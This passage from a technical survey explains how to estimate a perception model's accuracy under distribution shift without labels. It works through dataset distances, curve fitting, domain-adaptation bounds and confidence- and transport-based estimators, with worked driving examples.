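Löhdefink and colleagues use a second network, an autoencoder, instead of the perception model's activations. The autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller representation and then rebuilds it. They train it on the same images as their perception model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Training the autoencoder needs no labels because the correct output is the input image itself. An autoencoder trained on German streets in good weather should be worse at rebuilding scenes unlike those.

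The quality of the rebuilt image is its peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB),

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A typical error of 8 brightness levels gives about 30 dB, and one of 25 levels gives about 20 dB.

The researchers make one histogram of these scores for the training images and another for a batch of new images. They compare the two with the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If the first histogram is pictured as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape it into the second, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. If the training images score 29 and 31 dB in equal numbers and the new images 20 and 24 dB, half of the earth moves 9 dB and half moves 7 dB, so the distance is 8 dB.

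Other measures for histograms ignore how far the earth has to move. Flovik (2024), in *Quantifying Distribution Shifts and Uncertainties for Enhanced Model Robustness in Machine Learning*, which uses simulated gases rather than images, gives the formula for one of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

If P describes the new data and Q the training data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is infinite when even one new image has a score in a bin that is empty in the training histogram. The related Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both histograms with their average, and it stays between 0 and 1. But it reaches its maximum once the histograms no longer overlap, so a 3 dB drop in scores that separates them gives the same distance as a 20 dB drop.

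Löhdefink and colleagues trained one autoencoder on Cityscapes, which contains images from German cities, and another on the American BDD dataset. The table shows the distance in dB from each training set to five datasets.

| New images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 0 | 0.68 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| BDD, training | 8.53 | 0 |
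| BDD, validation | 8.29 | 0.51 |
| KITTI | 9.41 | 3.77 |

The distance depends strongly on which dataset it is measured from. BDD is more than 8 dB from Cityscapes, but Cityscapes is less than 1 dB from BDD, possibly because BDD's images are more varied. No single threshold for "too far" can therefore suit every dataset. The researchers suggest using twice the distance from a dataset to validation images from the same source, which gives 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 1.02 dB for BDD. Under this rule, a model trained on BDD could be used on Cityscapes, but not vice versa.

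They prefer the earth mover's distance to a simple average because they expect it to be less sensitive to a few unusual images. Their results don't show a benefit, since in all eight comparisons between different collections the distance equals the difference between the two mean scores to within about 0.01 dB. The distance and the difference in means can differ only if some of the new scores are higher and others lower. If the new images in the example above scored 25 and 35 dB, the means would be equal but the earth mover's distance would be 4 dB.

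Both calculations could fail to distinguish rainy-night images from daytime ones. A mostly black frame can be rebuilt with little error, which raises its score, while unfamiliar reflections and raindrops lower it. If the two effects cancel out within each frame, the rainy-night frames will look as familiar as daytime images.

### Sample size, cost and choice of network

The measures also make different practical demands.

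| Measure | New images needed | Main computation | Network used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | No fixed minimum, but noisy if few | Every pair of images | Any feature network |
| Fréchet | More than the number of features, for a full covariance matrix | Means, covariances and a matrix root | Any feature network |
| SafeML | Batches of 15 to 140 in published examples | One comparison per feature and class, often repeated for resampling | None for raw inputs, otherwise a feature network; the classifier's answers for sorting |
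| Anomaly-based | No fixed minimum, since it scores each image separately | A histogram lookup per component | A chosen network, such as the one under test |
| Reconstruction | A batch, so that a few odd images don't dominate | Running an autoencoder on every image | An autoencoder trained on the same data |

For 10,000 training images and 10,000 new ones, MMD compares about 200 million pairs. That is manageable in a data centre but difficult in a car, although a random sample of pairs gives a reasonable estimate. SafeML's resampling is also slow, so *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) added the Epps–Singleton test, which compares averages of wave-like functions of the data and gives a probability without resampling.

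The same group has tried to calculate how many samples SafeML needs. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad and colleagues simulated cars with safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles, and a standard calculation gave 91 samples. They raised this to 120, or four seconds of data at 30 samples a second. A resampling method that assumes no particular distribution later gave 140.

These numbers are probably too low for street images, because both calculations are valid only for independent samples. Four seconds of video recorded at a red light contain 120 frames but hardly more information than a single frame. The company's 10,000 frames may represent only a few hundred distinct scenes.

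With enough frames, by contrast, nearly any two datasets show statistically significant differences, including two recorded on the same street a week apart. If the training set is much larger than a batch of n independent images, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.19 for 50 images but only 0.014 for 10,000. The company should therefore look at the size of the distance as well as its significance. It also has to keep the batch size fixed, because the Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling statistics, as usually defined, grow with the number of samples even if the underlying difference stays the same.

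The choice of network matters most for the people a detector misses. The detector's own features reflect what it responds to, so they are less likely to register irrelevant changes such as the colour of the sky. But if the detector responds to a person in a dark coat as it does to a wall, it misses the person and produces a feature vector like that of an empty street. The training data contain plenty of empty streets, so the distance stays small. A separate network need not share this weakness, but it may react to changes that matter less to the model under test. With Löhdefink and colleagues' autoencoder, the distance from Cityscapes to KITTI was greater than the distance to BDD, although the perception model lost much less accuracy on KITTI.

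The distance also changes when the contents of the frames change, whichever network supplies the features. A large distance, like the drop in the number of boxes, therefore can't show whether fewer people are out or the detector is missing more of them.

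## Predicting a performance drop from dataset dissimilarity

To turn a distance into an estimate of accuracy, a tester needs to know how the detector performs on other labelled datasets at various distances from the training set. If recall falls steadily as the distance grows, the tester can fit a curve to these results and use it to predict the expected recall on unlabelled data.

### Fitting the curve

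The easiest way to get many labelled datasets is to darken the images in an existing one or add rain to them, then reuse the labels. Suppose the company makes five altered versions of its daytime test set, runs the detector on each and measures dissimilarity on a scale that starts at 0 for the unaltered images. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Labelled dataset | Dissimilarity | Recall |
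|---|---|---|
| Daytime, unaltered | 0 | 0.90 |
| Slightly darker | 1 | 0.86 |
| Light rain | 2 | 0.79 |
| Much darker | 3 | 0.75 |
| Heavy rain | 4 | 0.64 |
| Much darker, with heavy rain | 5 | 0.60 |

The best-fitting straight line is

recall = 0.914 − 0.063 × dissimilarity.

If the 10,000 rainy-night frames have a dissimilarity of 4.5, the line predicts a recall of 0.63.

The six points don't lie exactly on the line, so the prediction needs an uncertainty band. For one new dataset at dissimilarity x₀, the standard 95% band is the predicted value plus or minus

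t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where n is the number of labelled datasets, x̄ their mean dissimilarity and s the typical gap between a point and the line, here 0.019. The factor t allows for the small number of points and is 2.78 for six. The band is then ±0.06, so recall should lie between 0.57 and 0.69.

This would show whether the detector had missed 1,900 pedestrians or 11,400, which could not be determined from the number of boxes. If precision held at 0.95, the band implies that the detector missed between about 7,700 and 12,900, which rules out the lower figure.

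All of this assumes that real rain at night affects the detector as artificial rain does. The band does not include the uncertainty in that assumption, because it reflects only the scatter among six versions of the same images from the same streets. Extrapolation is even riskier, since the line predicts a negative recall for any dissimilarity above 14.5.

Fraunhofer IESE built a curve of this kind for traffic signs. It took a random half of a German traffic-sign dataset and applied one corruption, such as blur, to the first 75% of the images and another, such as fog, to the last 75%, so the middle 50% had both. It then formed 1,500 batches of 50 images and fitted a second-degree polynomial to the batches' distances and errors. Its scores in the previous section are error rates predicted from such curves. The Cityscapes scores mean that the person detector should have been wrong nearly half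 the time, but Fraunhofer IESE did not report the detector's actual errors on Cityscapes, so this prediction remains untested.

### Writing the curve into a requirement

A developer can meet a requirement such as "recall must be at least 0.85" by using an easy test set. The Thales researchers' proposal would prevent this by writing the permitted curve of performance against dataset distance into the requirement. Developers would then test the model on datasets at several distances and compare the resulting curve with the permitted one.

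The company might require a recall of at least 0.75 up to a dissimilarity of 3 and at least 0.60 up to 5. All six datasets in the table meet this requirement, two of them narrowly. But the lower edge of the band at a dissimilarity of 5 is 0.54, so the detector fails if the requirement applies to the band rather than to the measured points. The requirement covers dissimilarities only up to 5, where the evidence stops. If new frames had a dissimilarity of 7, the company would have no verified grounds for driving in those conditions.

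Such a requirement has to fix the dissimilarity measure and the network that supplies the features. If the features come from the detector itself, retraining the detector changes the scale, and a dissimilarity of 3 no longer means what it did when the company wrote the requirement. The requirement should also name the kinds of change to test. A detector may work in darkness but fail in snow at the same dissimilarity, because the number measures only the size of the change.

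### Prediction errors on altered images and real collections

*Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Model Performance via Anomaly-Based Dataset Dissimilarity Measures* tests the whole procedure with the Thales measures. The table shows the root mean square error of the predicted performance, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. LeNet-5 is a small, early image classifier, tested with two types of artificial neuron (tanh and ReLU). ResNet-18 is a much larger classifier.

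| Variant | LeNet-5 (tanh) | LeNet-5 (ReLU) | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM0 | 0.132 | 0.056 | – |
| PM2 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| PM3 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.099 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 0.05 means that about a third of predictions are off by more than 5 percentage points. For ResNet-18, about a third are off by more than 10 to 13 points. Changing the type of neuron in LeNet-5 more than halved PM0's error. PM2 was the best variant for one network and the worse of two for another. A company therefore can't simply choose the variant that did best in a published test.

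In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) fitted their curves to far more datasets and tested the curves on real datasets. They made 3,000 altered datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday photographs. In each, they replaced the backgrounds with patches of other photographs and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a shift in brightness. Accuracy fell consistently as the Fréchet distance from the training set grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

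They then predicted accuracy on five real collections using a straight line fitted to the distance. They also used a neural network that received the distance, the mean of the features and a summary of their covariance, so it had information about how a dataset differed as well as how much. For comparison, they predicted accuracy from the share of images on which the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.7. The table gives percentages.

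| Real dataset | Actual accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The line was about 14 points too low on two of the five datasets, while the neural network was never off by more than about 4. Confidence worked well for photographs and badly for digits, and its error depended on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the root mean square error on photographs from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and nobody can choose the best threshold without labels. The neural network's results are encouraging, but five datasets are too few to show that it would work on others.

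For object detection, *Evaluating the robustness of ML models to out-of-distribution data through similarity analysis* reports that the relative Fréchet and kernel distances correlate with the drop in average precision on unseen data. This supports using the distances to rank datasets by difficulty, but a correlation alone doesn't show how accurately they would predict average precision.

### What happens under natural shifts

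Artificial corruptions are convenient for fitting a curve because they are easy to produce at any strength. The main objection is that real shifts may not lie on the same curve. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, using 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They fitted straight lines to results on one group of artificial corruptions, then used the lines to predict accuracy on different corruptions and on natural shifts. The natural shifts included a newly collected test set, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The study also used ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs selected to be hard for an ImageNet classifier.

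The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence and difference of confidences use the classifier's confidence scores instead of a distance between datasets.

| Estimator | New corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Average confidence | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.476 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.039 | above 0.092 | above 0.476 |
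| MMD | below 0.076 | 0.10 | above 0.476 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.389 |

The Fréchet distance tied for the best result on new corruptions but did worse on natural shifts than average confidence, which needs no curve. Good results on held-out corruptions are therefore weak evidence that a curve will work on the road, and a company that validates its curve only on more artificial rain could badly misjudge how well it works.

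Results on driving data are more mixed. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, used OpenLane, a driving dataset with recordings labelled by weather, time of day and type of place. They trained a lane detector on the most common condition of each kind (clear weather, daytime and residential areas) and tested several estimators on recordings from the other conditions. The estimators had to predict the detector's F1 score on each recording of about 200 frames. The table gives the detector's actual F1 score in each new condition and the average error of three estimators. LanePerf, the researchers' own method, is a network that combines features of the whole image with features of the detected lanes.

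| Training condition → new condition | Actual F1 | Fréchet error | Average-confidence error | LanePerf error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear → rain | 0.47 | 0.180 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Clear → fog | 0.63 | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| Day → night | 0.61 | 0.190 | 0.098 | 0.113 |
| Residential → highway | 0.60 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Residential → urban | 0.41 | 0.206 | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| Residential → car park | 0.37 | 0.249 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
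| Average of all ten shifts | | 0.168 | 0.130 | 0.117 |

An average error of 0.168 is large when the scores for whole conditions range only from 0.37 to 0.63. Average confidence did better, but two confidence methods that are more elaborate did slightly worse than the Fréchet distance. One of them, difference of confidences (0.176), was the best method in Guillory and colleagues' tests. Confidence has done better than distance more often than not, but the best confidence method seems to depend on the task.

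The set-up also puts distance at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues fitted the line only to recordings from the training condition, so it had to extrapolate to every new condition. They also calculated the distance from the features of lanes that the detector had found, so missed lanes did not affect it. Adding features of the whole image helped, but a version of LanePerf that used only those features did worst of the versions tested. Apparently, how a scene looks is not enough to predict performance without information about what the model does with it.

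*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test of natural shift, although its images are of plankton in a Swiss lake, taken by an underwater camera at a fixed depth. The researchers trained classifiers on a dataset with 35 classes, then had images from ten other days labelled by hand. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on the original test set to 77% on those days, even though the camera and its position were the same.

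They described each image by 67 features, such as colour and shape, and compared datasets using the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two histograms from 0 to 1. When they used the labels to compare each class separately, larger distances went with larger performance drops, more clearly for F1 than for accuracy. Without labels, they had to compare all the images together. According to the main text, this works reasonably well for F1 but not for accuracy, whereas according to an appendix, neither drop correlates well with the distance. The appendix's more cautious reading seems right, because there were only ten days of data.

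A plausible reason accuracy was harder to predict is that it depends mostly on the common plankton classes, while the F1 score here is an average that counts common and rare classes equally. On one of the ten days, a single easily recognised class dominated the lake, which made the images less like the training set but kept accuracy high. The F1 score fell, partly because it tends to be artificially low for classes with very few images.

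Chen and colleagues also improved their classifier and found that the new one lost less performance at the same distance. A curve therefore applies to only one model, and developers have to measure it again after retraining.

A performance drop between two datasets can depend on which one the detector was trained on. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, a 2026 study, found that detectors trained on Cityscapes did best on average across the test datasets, but that Cityscapes was the hardest dataset to test on. Average mAP was 0.115 on Cityscapes and 0.213 on the easiest dataset. The Fréchet distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this asymmetry. The study attributes part of the asymmetry to labelling policy. If two teams of labellers follow different rules, a score can drop without the detector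 performing any worse. Wu and colleagues abandoned an earlier plan to compare whole datasets for this reason.

### What the theory guarantees

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues relates error in new conditions to the distance between datasets. It applies to classifiers with two possible answers. In the form given by *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), it is

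ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + β.

Here h is the classifier, S is the source (the familiar conditions) and T is the target (the new conditions). The left side is the error rate the company wants to know, and ε_S(h) is the error rate in familiar conditions, which the company can measure with the labels it has.

The term d(S, T) is a special kind of distance. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, it depends on how much two classifiers disagree with each other in each set of conditions. Let H be the family of classifiers that the training process could produce. Then

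d(S, T) = 2 × max |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs h₁ and h₂ in H, and P_S and P_T are the shares of source and target inputs on which the pair disagree. This needs no labels. The last term, β, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves β. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their disagreement on the target. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½d(S, T). They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

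Suppose a classifier that decides whether anyone is on a crossing is wrong on 5% of daytime frames. The pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between day and night disagrees on 10% of frames by day and 40% at night, so ½d(S, T) is 0.30. If β is 0.02, the error at night is at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02, or 37%. It could still be 5% or lower, because a greater distance raises the upper limit on the error but not necessarily the error itself.

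A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small error, because β may be large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that if no single classifier works well in both conditions, making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot fix the problem. With β at 0.30, the error ceiling in the example would be 65%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The company also can't calculate β, because that would require labels for the rainy-night frames.

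The distance term is also a problem for large neural networks, because H is then so varied that it probably contains pairs of classifiers that nearly always agree by day and nearly always disagree at night. Such pairs would push the ceiling towards 100%. Researchers instead estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more often this classifier succeeds, the larger the distance, a link that *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) derives. Guillory and colleagues tested two such measures on natural shifts, and neither did significantly better than assuming that accuracy would not drop.

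Theorists have since looked for tighter guarantees. The bounds in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) include a discrepancy that depends on the particular classifier. In a related approach, testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and may reject the target data if it can't guarantee a low error on them. That would suit a car company, which could keep its cars off the road on rainy nights if the algorithm rejected data from those conditions.

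Researchers have also begun to check how often bounds hold in practice. *ODD* (2025) tests several methods on real shifts and reports their coverage, the share of accuracy predictions that were no higher than the true accuracy. A company could measure coverage for the lower edge of its own band on labelled datasets it left out when fitting the curve.

### Unfamiliar but easy, familiar but hard

The method can underestimate accuracy when images are easy to classify but differ from the training set. The Caltech photographs mostly have a prominent object and a simple background, whereas the training set has cluttered scenes. The Fréchet distance was therefore large, and the line predicted an accuracy of 79.8% when the true figure was 93.4%. Similarly, fog in the OpenLane recordings did not lower the lane detector's F1 score, which was 0.63 in fog and 0.61 in clear weather.

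Empty streets could mislead the company in the same way. Its six labelled datasets all show the same people, so using the curve assumes that any dissimilarity comes from darkness and rain. If 2 of the 4.5 units came from emptier streets, the company should read the curve at 2.5, where the predicted recall is 0.76 instead of 0.63. The company can check this with labelled daytime frames that show few people. If these frames are far from the training set but recall on them stays at 0.90, the company should add them to the graph, which will widen the band.

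Overestimating accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. On ImageNet-A, assuming no drop overstates accuracy by 0.87 on average, and every distance measure that Guillory and colleagues tried did worse than predicting accuracy from the model's average confidence, which had an error of 0.476. Since true accuracy on these photographs is close to zero, such large errors must mostly be overestimates.

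Accuracy can drop even on a new test set designed to match the original. *Re-Assessing Accuracy Degradation* (Anzaku, 2025) examined 564 classifiers on new test sets built by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped, and differences between the datasets did not fully explain the drop. Adjusting for the models' uncertainty made it much smaller, so part of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the models.

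Performance can drop even when the distance is zero. Suppose the company's labellers had left out people in wheelchairs, as the dictionary definition of "pedestrian" does, and a regulator now requires the detector to find them. The images are the same, but the correct answers have changed, so recall may fall. In the bound, this change appears only in β, and no estimator can detect it from unlabelled images.

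### Better curves and more modest uses

One remedy is to fit the curve to real shifts instead of artificial ones. When Guillory and colleagues did this, predictions for ImageNet-A improved for every method that used a fitted line, although the distances still did worse than average confidence. Suitable data is hard to find, because each labelled dataset adds only one point to the curve and the most useful points would come from rainy nights. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Performance of Deep Neural Networks Using Model Conformance* argues that assuming some labelled data from the new environment is unrealistic in many settings. Once the company has labelled enough rainy-night frames, it can measure recall directly instead of predicting it.

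A distance that measures one meaningful difference between datasets may also work better than a general one. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) studies models that map the road from a vehicle's sensor data. It groups scenes by how much their road shapes differ from those in the training data and measures performance in each group. The curve shows how sensitive a model is to unfamiliar road shapes. This gives engineers a clearer idea of what data to collect than a distance that mixes road shape with weather and traffic.

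The distance can also be learned. *TabMF* (2026) trains a network to represent whole tabular datasets, then measures the distance between the representations. Across nine tasks with real shifts, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published drop in accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. This is the strongest recent evidence that distance predicts a performance drop, but it concerns tables rather than images, and the paper cautions that nine tasks are too few to rank the methods.

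A company can also use the distance to trigger an alarm, without predicting accuracy. Sikar and Garcez (2024) argue in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that a system should stop or hand over control once the shift exceeds a tested limit. They trained a network to steer a simulated car, then brightened or darkened its images by up to 120 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. With brightened images, the car still steered acceptably at 40 levels, barely followed the road at 80 and failed at 120. They also measured how much the brightness histograms of two frames overlap, where 1 is complete overlap. For two pairs of frames, the overlap was 0.63 and 0.37 at a shift of 40 levels, and 0.28 and 0.16 at 80. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore separate usable from unusable images in these examples, but only for changes in brightness.

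An alarm of this kind would keep the company's cars off the road on rainy nights until someone had labelled some frames. If the detector turned out to work well in those conditions, the company would have lost only time and the cost of labelling.

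## Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

Models often become less confident when conditions get harder, and measuring their confidence requires no labels. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, average confidence predicted accuracy under natural distribution shifts better than the Fréchet distance or MMD. Later methods extract more information from the confidence scores or use the positions of an object detector's bounding boxes.

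### Three estimates from the same ten predictions

Suppose a company has a classifier that decides whether anyone is on a crossing. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which is at least 0.5 because there are only two possible answers. The company has ten labelled daytime images and ten unlabelled images from rainy nights. These numbers are invented, and a real test would use thousands of images.

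| Images | Confidence in each answer | Average | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, labelled | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.74 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Night, unlabelled | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77, 0.71, 0.57 | 0.84 | Unknown |

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, which gives 84% for the night images. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on those images, meaning, for example, that answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. That is doubtful because the classifier is overconfident on the daytime images, where its average confidence is 0.92 but only 80% of its answers are right.

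Difference of confidences corrects for this by assuming that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

estimated accuracy = 0.80 − (0.92 − 0.84) = 0.72.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a third method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold t so that the share of labelled answers below t equals the share that are wrong. The share of new answers below t is then the estimated error rate. Two of the ten daytime answers are wrong, so two must fall below t, and t = 0.88 satisfies this. Five of the ten night answers fall below 0.88, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

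The two daytime answers below the threshold need not be the two wrong ones, because the threshold is set only to match the number of wrong answers. With so few labelled images, any threshold above 0.85 and up to 0.90 fits the daytime images equally well, and the estimate for the night ranges from 40% to 60% depending on the choice.

The three methods therefore give 84%, 72% and 50% for the same ten answers.

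### Tests on image classifiers

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many image collections, after rescaling each model's confidence to match its accuracy on labelled data from familiar conditions. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

| Collection and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
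| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Handwritten digits, other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Objects, same kinds as in training | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

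Thresholded confidence did best in every row, often by a wide margin. Rescaling mattered a lot for average confidence, which had an error of 33.5 points on satellite images without it.

In the "new kinds" rows, the classes keep their names but contain kinds of things that were absent from training. A pedestrian classifier trained only on adults would face the same problem with children. All three methods did badly here. For living things, Garg and colleagues fitted a line to the difference of confidences using labelled, shifted images of the familiar kinds. This cut the error on new kinds from 24.4 points to 13.3, which was still larger than the 10.2 points for thresholded confidence without a fitted line.

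Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model that helps explain why one threshold can work in different conditions. Suppose the classifier at the crossing relies partly on a person's outline and partly on the pedestrian light, which is usually green when somebody is crossing. Its errors and its least confident answers then both come from images in which the light suggests the wrong answer. If such images become twice as common, errors and low-confidence answers both double, and the threshold still gives the right accuracy. But if the outlines become less distinct, the method can overestimate accuracy. Rain at night probably makes outlines less distinct as well as making images with a misleading light more common.

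### Where confidence fails at sea

Confidence did much worse in a test on radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 71 groups of recordings, each lasting about a minute, from a coastal radar in Yantai, China. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target added to the data. Waves also reflect radar pulses, and these unwanted echoes changed with the state of the sea.

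The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one group of recordings, and tested each on the other 70. For each of the 560 combinations, they used several methods to estimate the detector's error rate without labels. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points. "Two classes" means target or no target, and further classes distinguish types of target.

| Classes | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Transport | Thresholded transport |
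|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

These averages give extra weight to recordings on which the detectors did badly, because the researchers grouped the results into ranges of true error rate and counted each range equally, however few recordings it contained. This probably makes the confidence methods look worse than a plain average would, since their estimates became less accurate as the true error rate rose. The weighting is still reasonable for judging safety, because a method is of little use if it is accurate only when the detector performs well.

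Thresholded confidence can also use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, instead of the highest probability. In the two-class radar test, this gave exactly the same result. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) prove why in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*. The method depends only on how the score ranks the answers, and with two classes all the common scores rank them the same way, so a developer with a two-class problem gains nothing by trying different ones. With three classes the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but a higher entropy.

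### Estimating errors by optimal transport

The confidence methods failed because the radar detectors were often wrong with high confidence. Zang and colleagues' own method instead checks for a change in how often the detector gives each answer. It uses optimal transport, the calculation behind the earth mover's distance, in three steps.

1. For each image and each possible label, calculate a cost. With two classes, the cost is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to that label.
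2. Give every image a label so that each label is as common as it was in training and the total cost is as low as possible.
3. Take the average cost as the estimated error rate.

Suppose that five of the ten daytime images show somebody on the crossing, and that the classifier predicts "person" for five of the ten. At night it predicts "person" for only two images, with confidences of 0.98 and 0.91. The method has to label five night images "person", so it relabels the three least confident "nobody" predictions, which have confidences of 0.57, 0.71 and 0.77. Their costs rise from 0.43, 0.29 and 0.23 to 0.57, 0.71 and 0.77. This raises the average cost over all ten images from 0.16 to 0.27, so the estimated accuracy is 73%.

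Average confidence is the same calculation without the rule about how common each label must be. Without that rule, every image keeps the label the model gave it, because that label always yields the lowest estimated error. The transport estimate of accuracy can therefore never be higher than the average confidence, which is 84% here.

The thresholded version counts how many costs exceed a limit fitted to labelled data. In the example, five costs exceed the limit of 0.12, so the estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as with thresholded confidence.

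If five of the ten night images show people, at least three of the classifier's answers must be wrong, because it reported only two people. The true error rate is then at least 30%, so the transport estimate of 27% is too low. Zang and colleagues prove only that their estimate is at least half of this minimum, or 15% here. A developer who trusts the assumed label frequencies should therefore also do this count.

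### Testing the assumption about class proportions

The whole transport method depends on each class being as common in use as in training. Two extreme cases show what happens when this assumption fails, or when it holds but gives the tester no useful information.

The method can report a 30% error rate for a classifier that is always right and completely confident. This happens if half of the training images showed people but only 20% of the night images do. To match the training proportions, the method has to relabel 30% of the night images, and it counts each one as an error.

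Suppose a classifier is completely confident in every answer and is run on 100 night images, 50 of which show people. It misses the people in 15 of those images and detects people in 15 of the empty ones. It still labels 50 images "person", which is the correct number, so the method relabels nothing and reports no errors, although 30% of the labels are wrong. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect errors that leave the class proportions unchanged.

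The assumption probably suited the radar recordings, because the same two buoys were in place throughout, one class was simulated, and the collection covers less than three days. None of the reported experiments deliberately varied the proportions. Errors of 2 to 4 points are therefore good evidence that the method works when the proportions are stable, but little evidence of how it performs when they change.

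A street is one of the other cases, because rain may keep people at home. The company is trying to find out how much of the drop in the number of boxes comes from people the model missed. If it assumed that as many people were out as during the day, it would attribute the whole drop to missed people.

### Box stability

These methods need one answer per image, while a detector returns a list of boxes. A developer can average the boxes' confidence scores, but a missed pedestrian has no box and so doesn't contribute to the average. The average is therefore more informative about precision than recall.

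Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments*, test whether a detector's boxes stay in place when they disturb the network. They run the detector on an image twice, once normally and once with dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. For one detector, the best setting zeroed 15% of the values after two of its stages. An algorithm pairs the boxes from the two runs to make the overall match as close as possible, and the average overlap of the pairs is the image's stability score.

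Suppose the detector finds three pedestrians, each in a box 40 pixels wide. With dropout, one box moves sideways by 4 pixels, another by 10, and the third disappears. The two boxes that moved have IoUs of 0.82 and 0.60 with their original positions, for an average of 0.71. (The paper uses a variant of IoU that also distinguishes between boxes that don't overlap.) The third pedestrian has no matching box and is left out of the average, so losing a box does not lower the score, although it is arguably the worst kind of instability.

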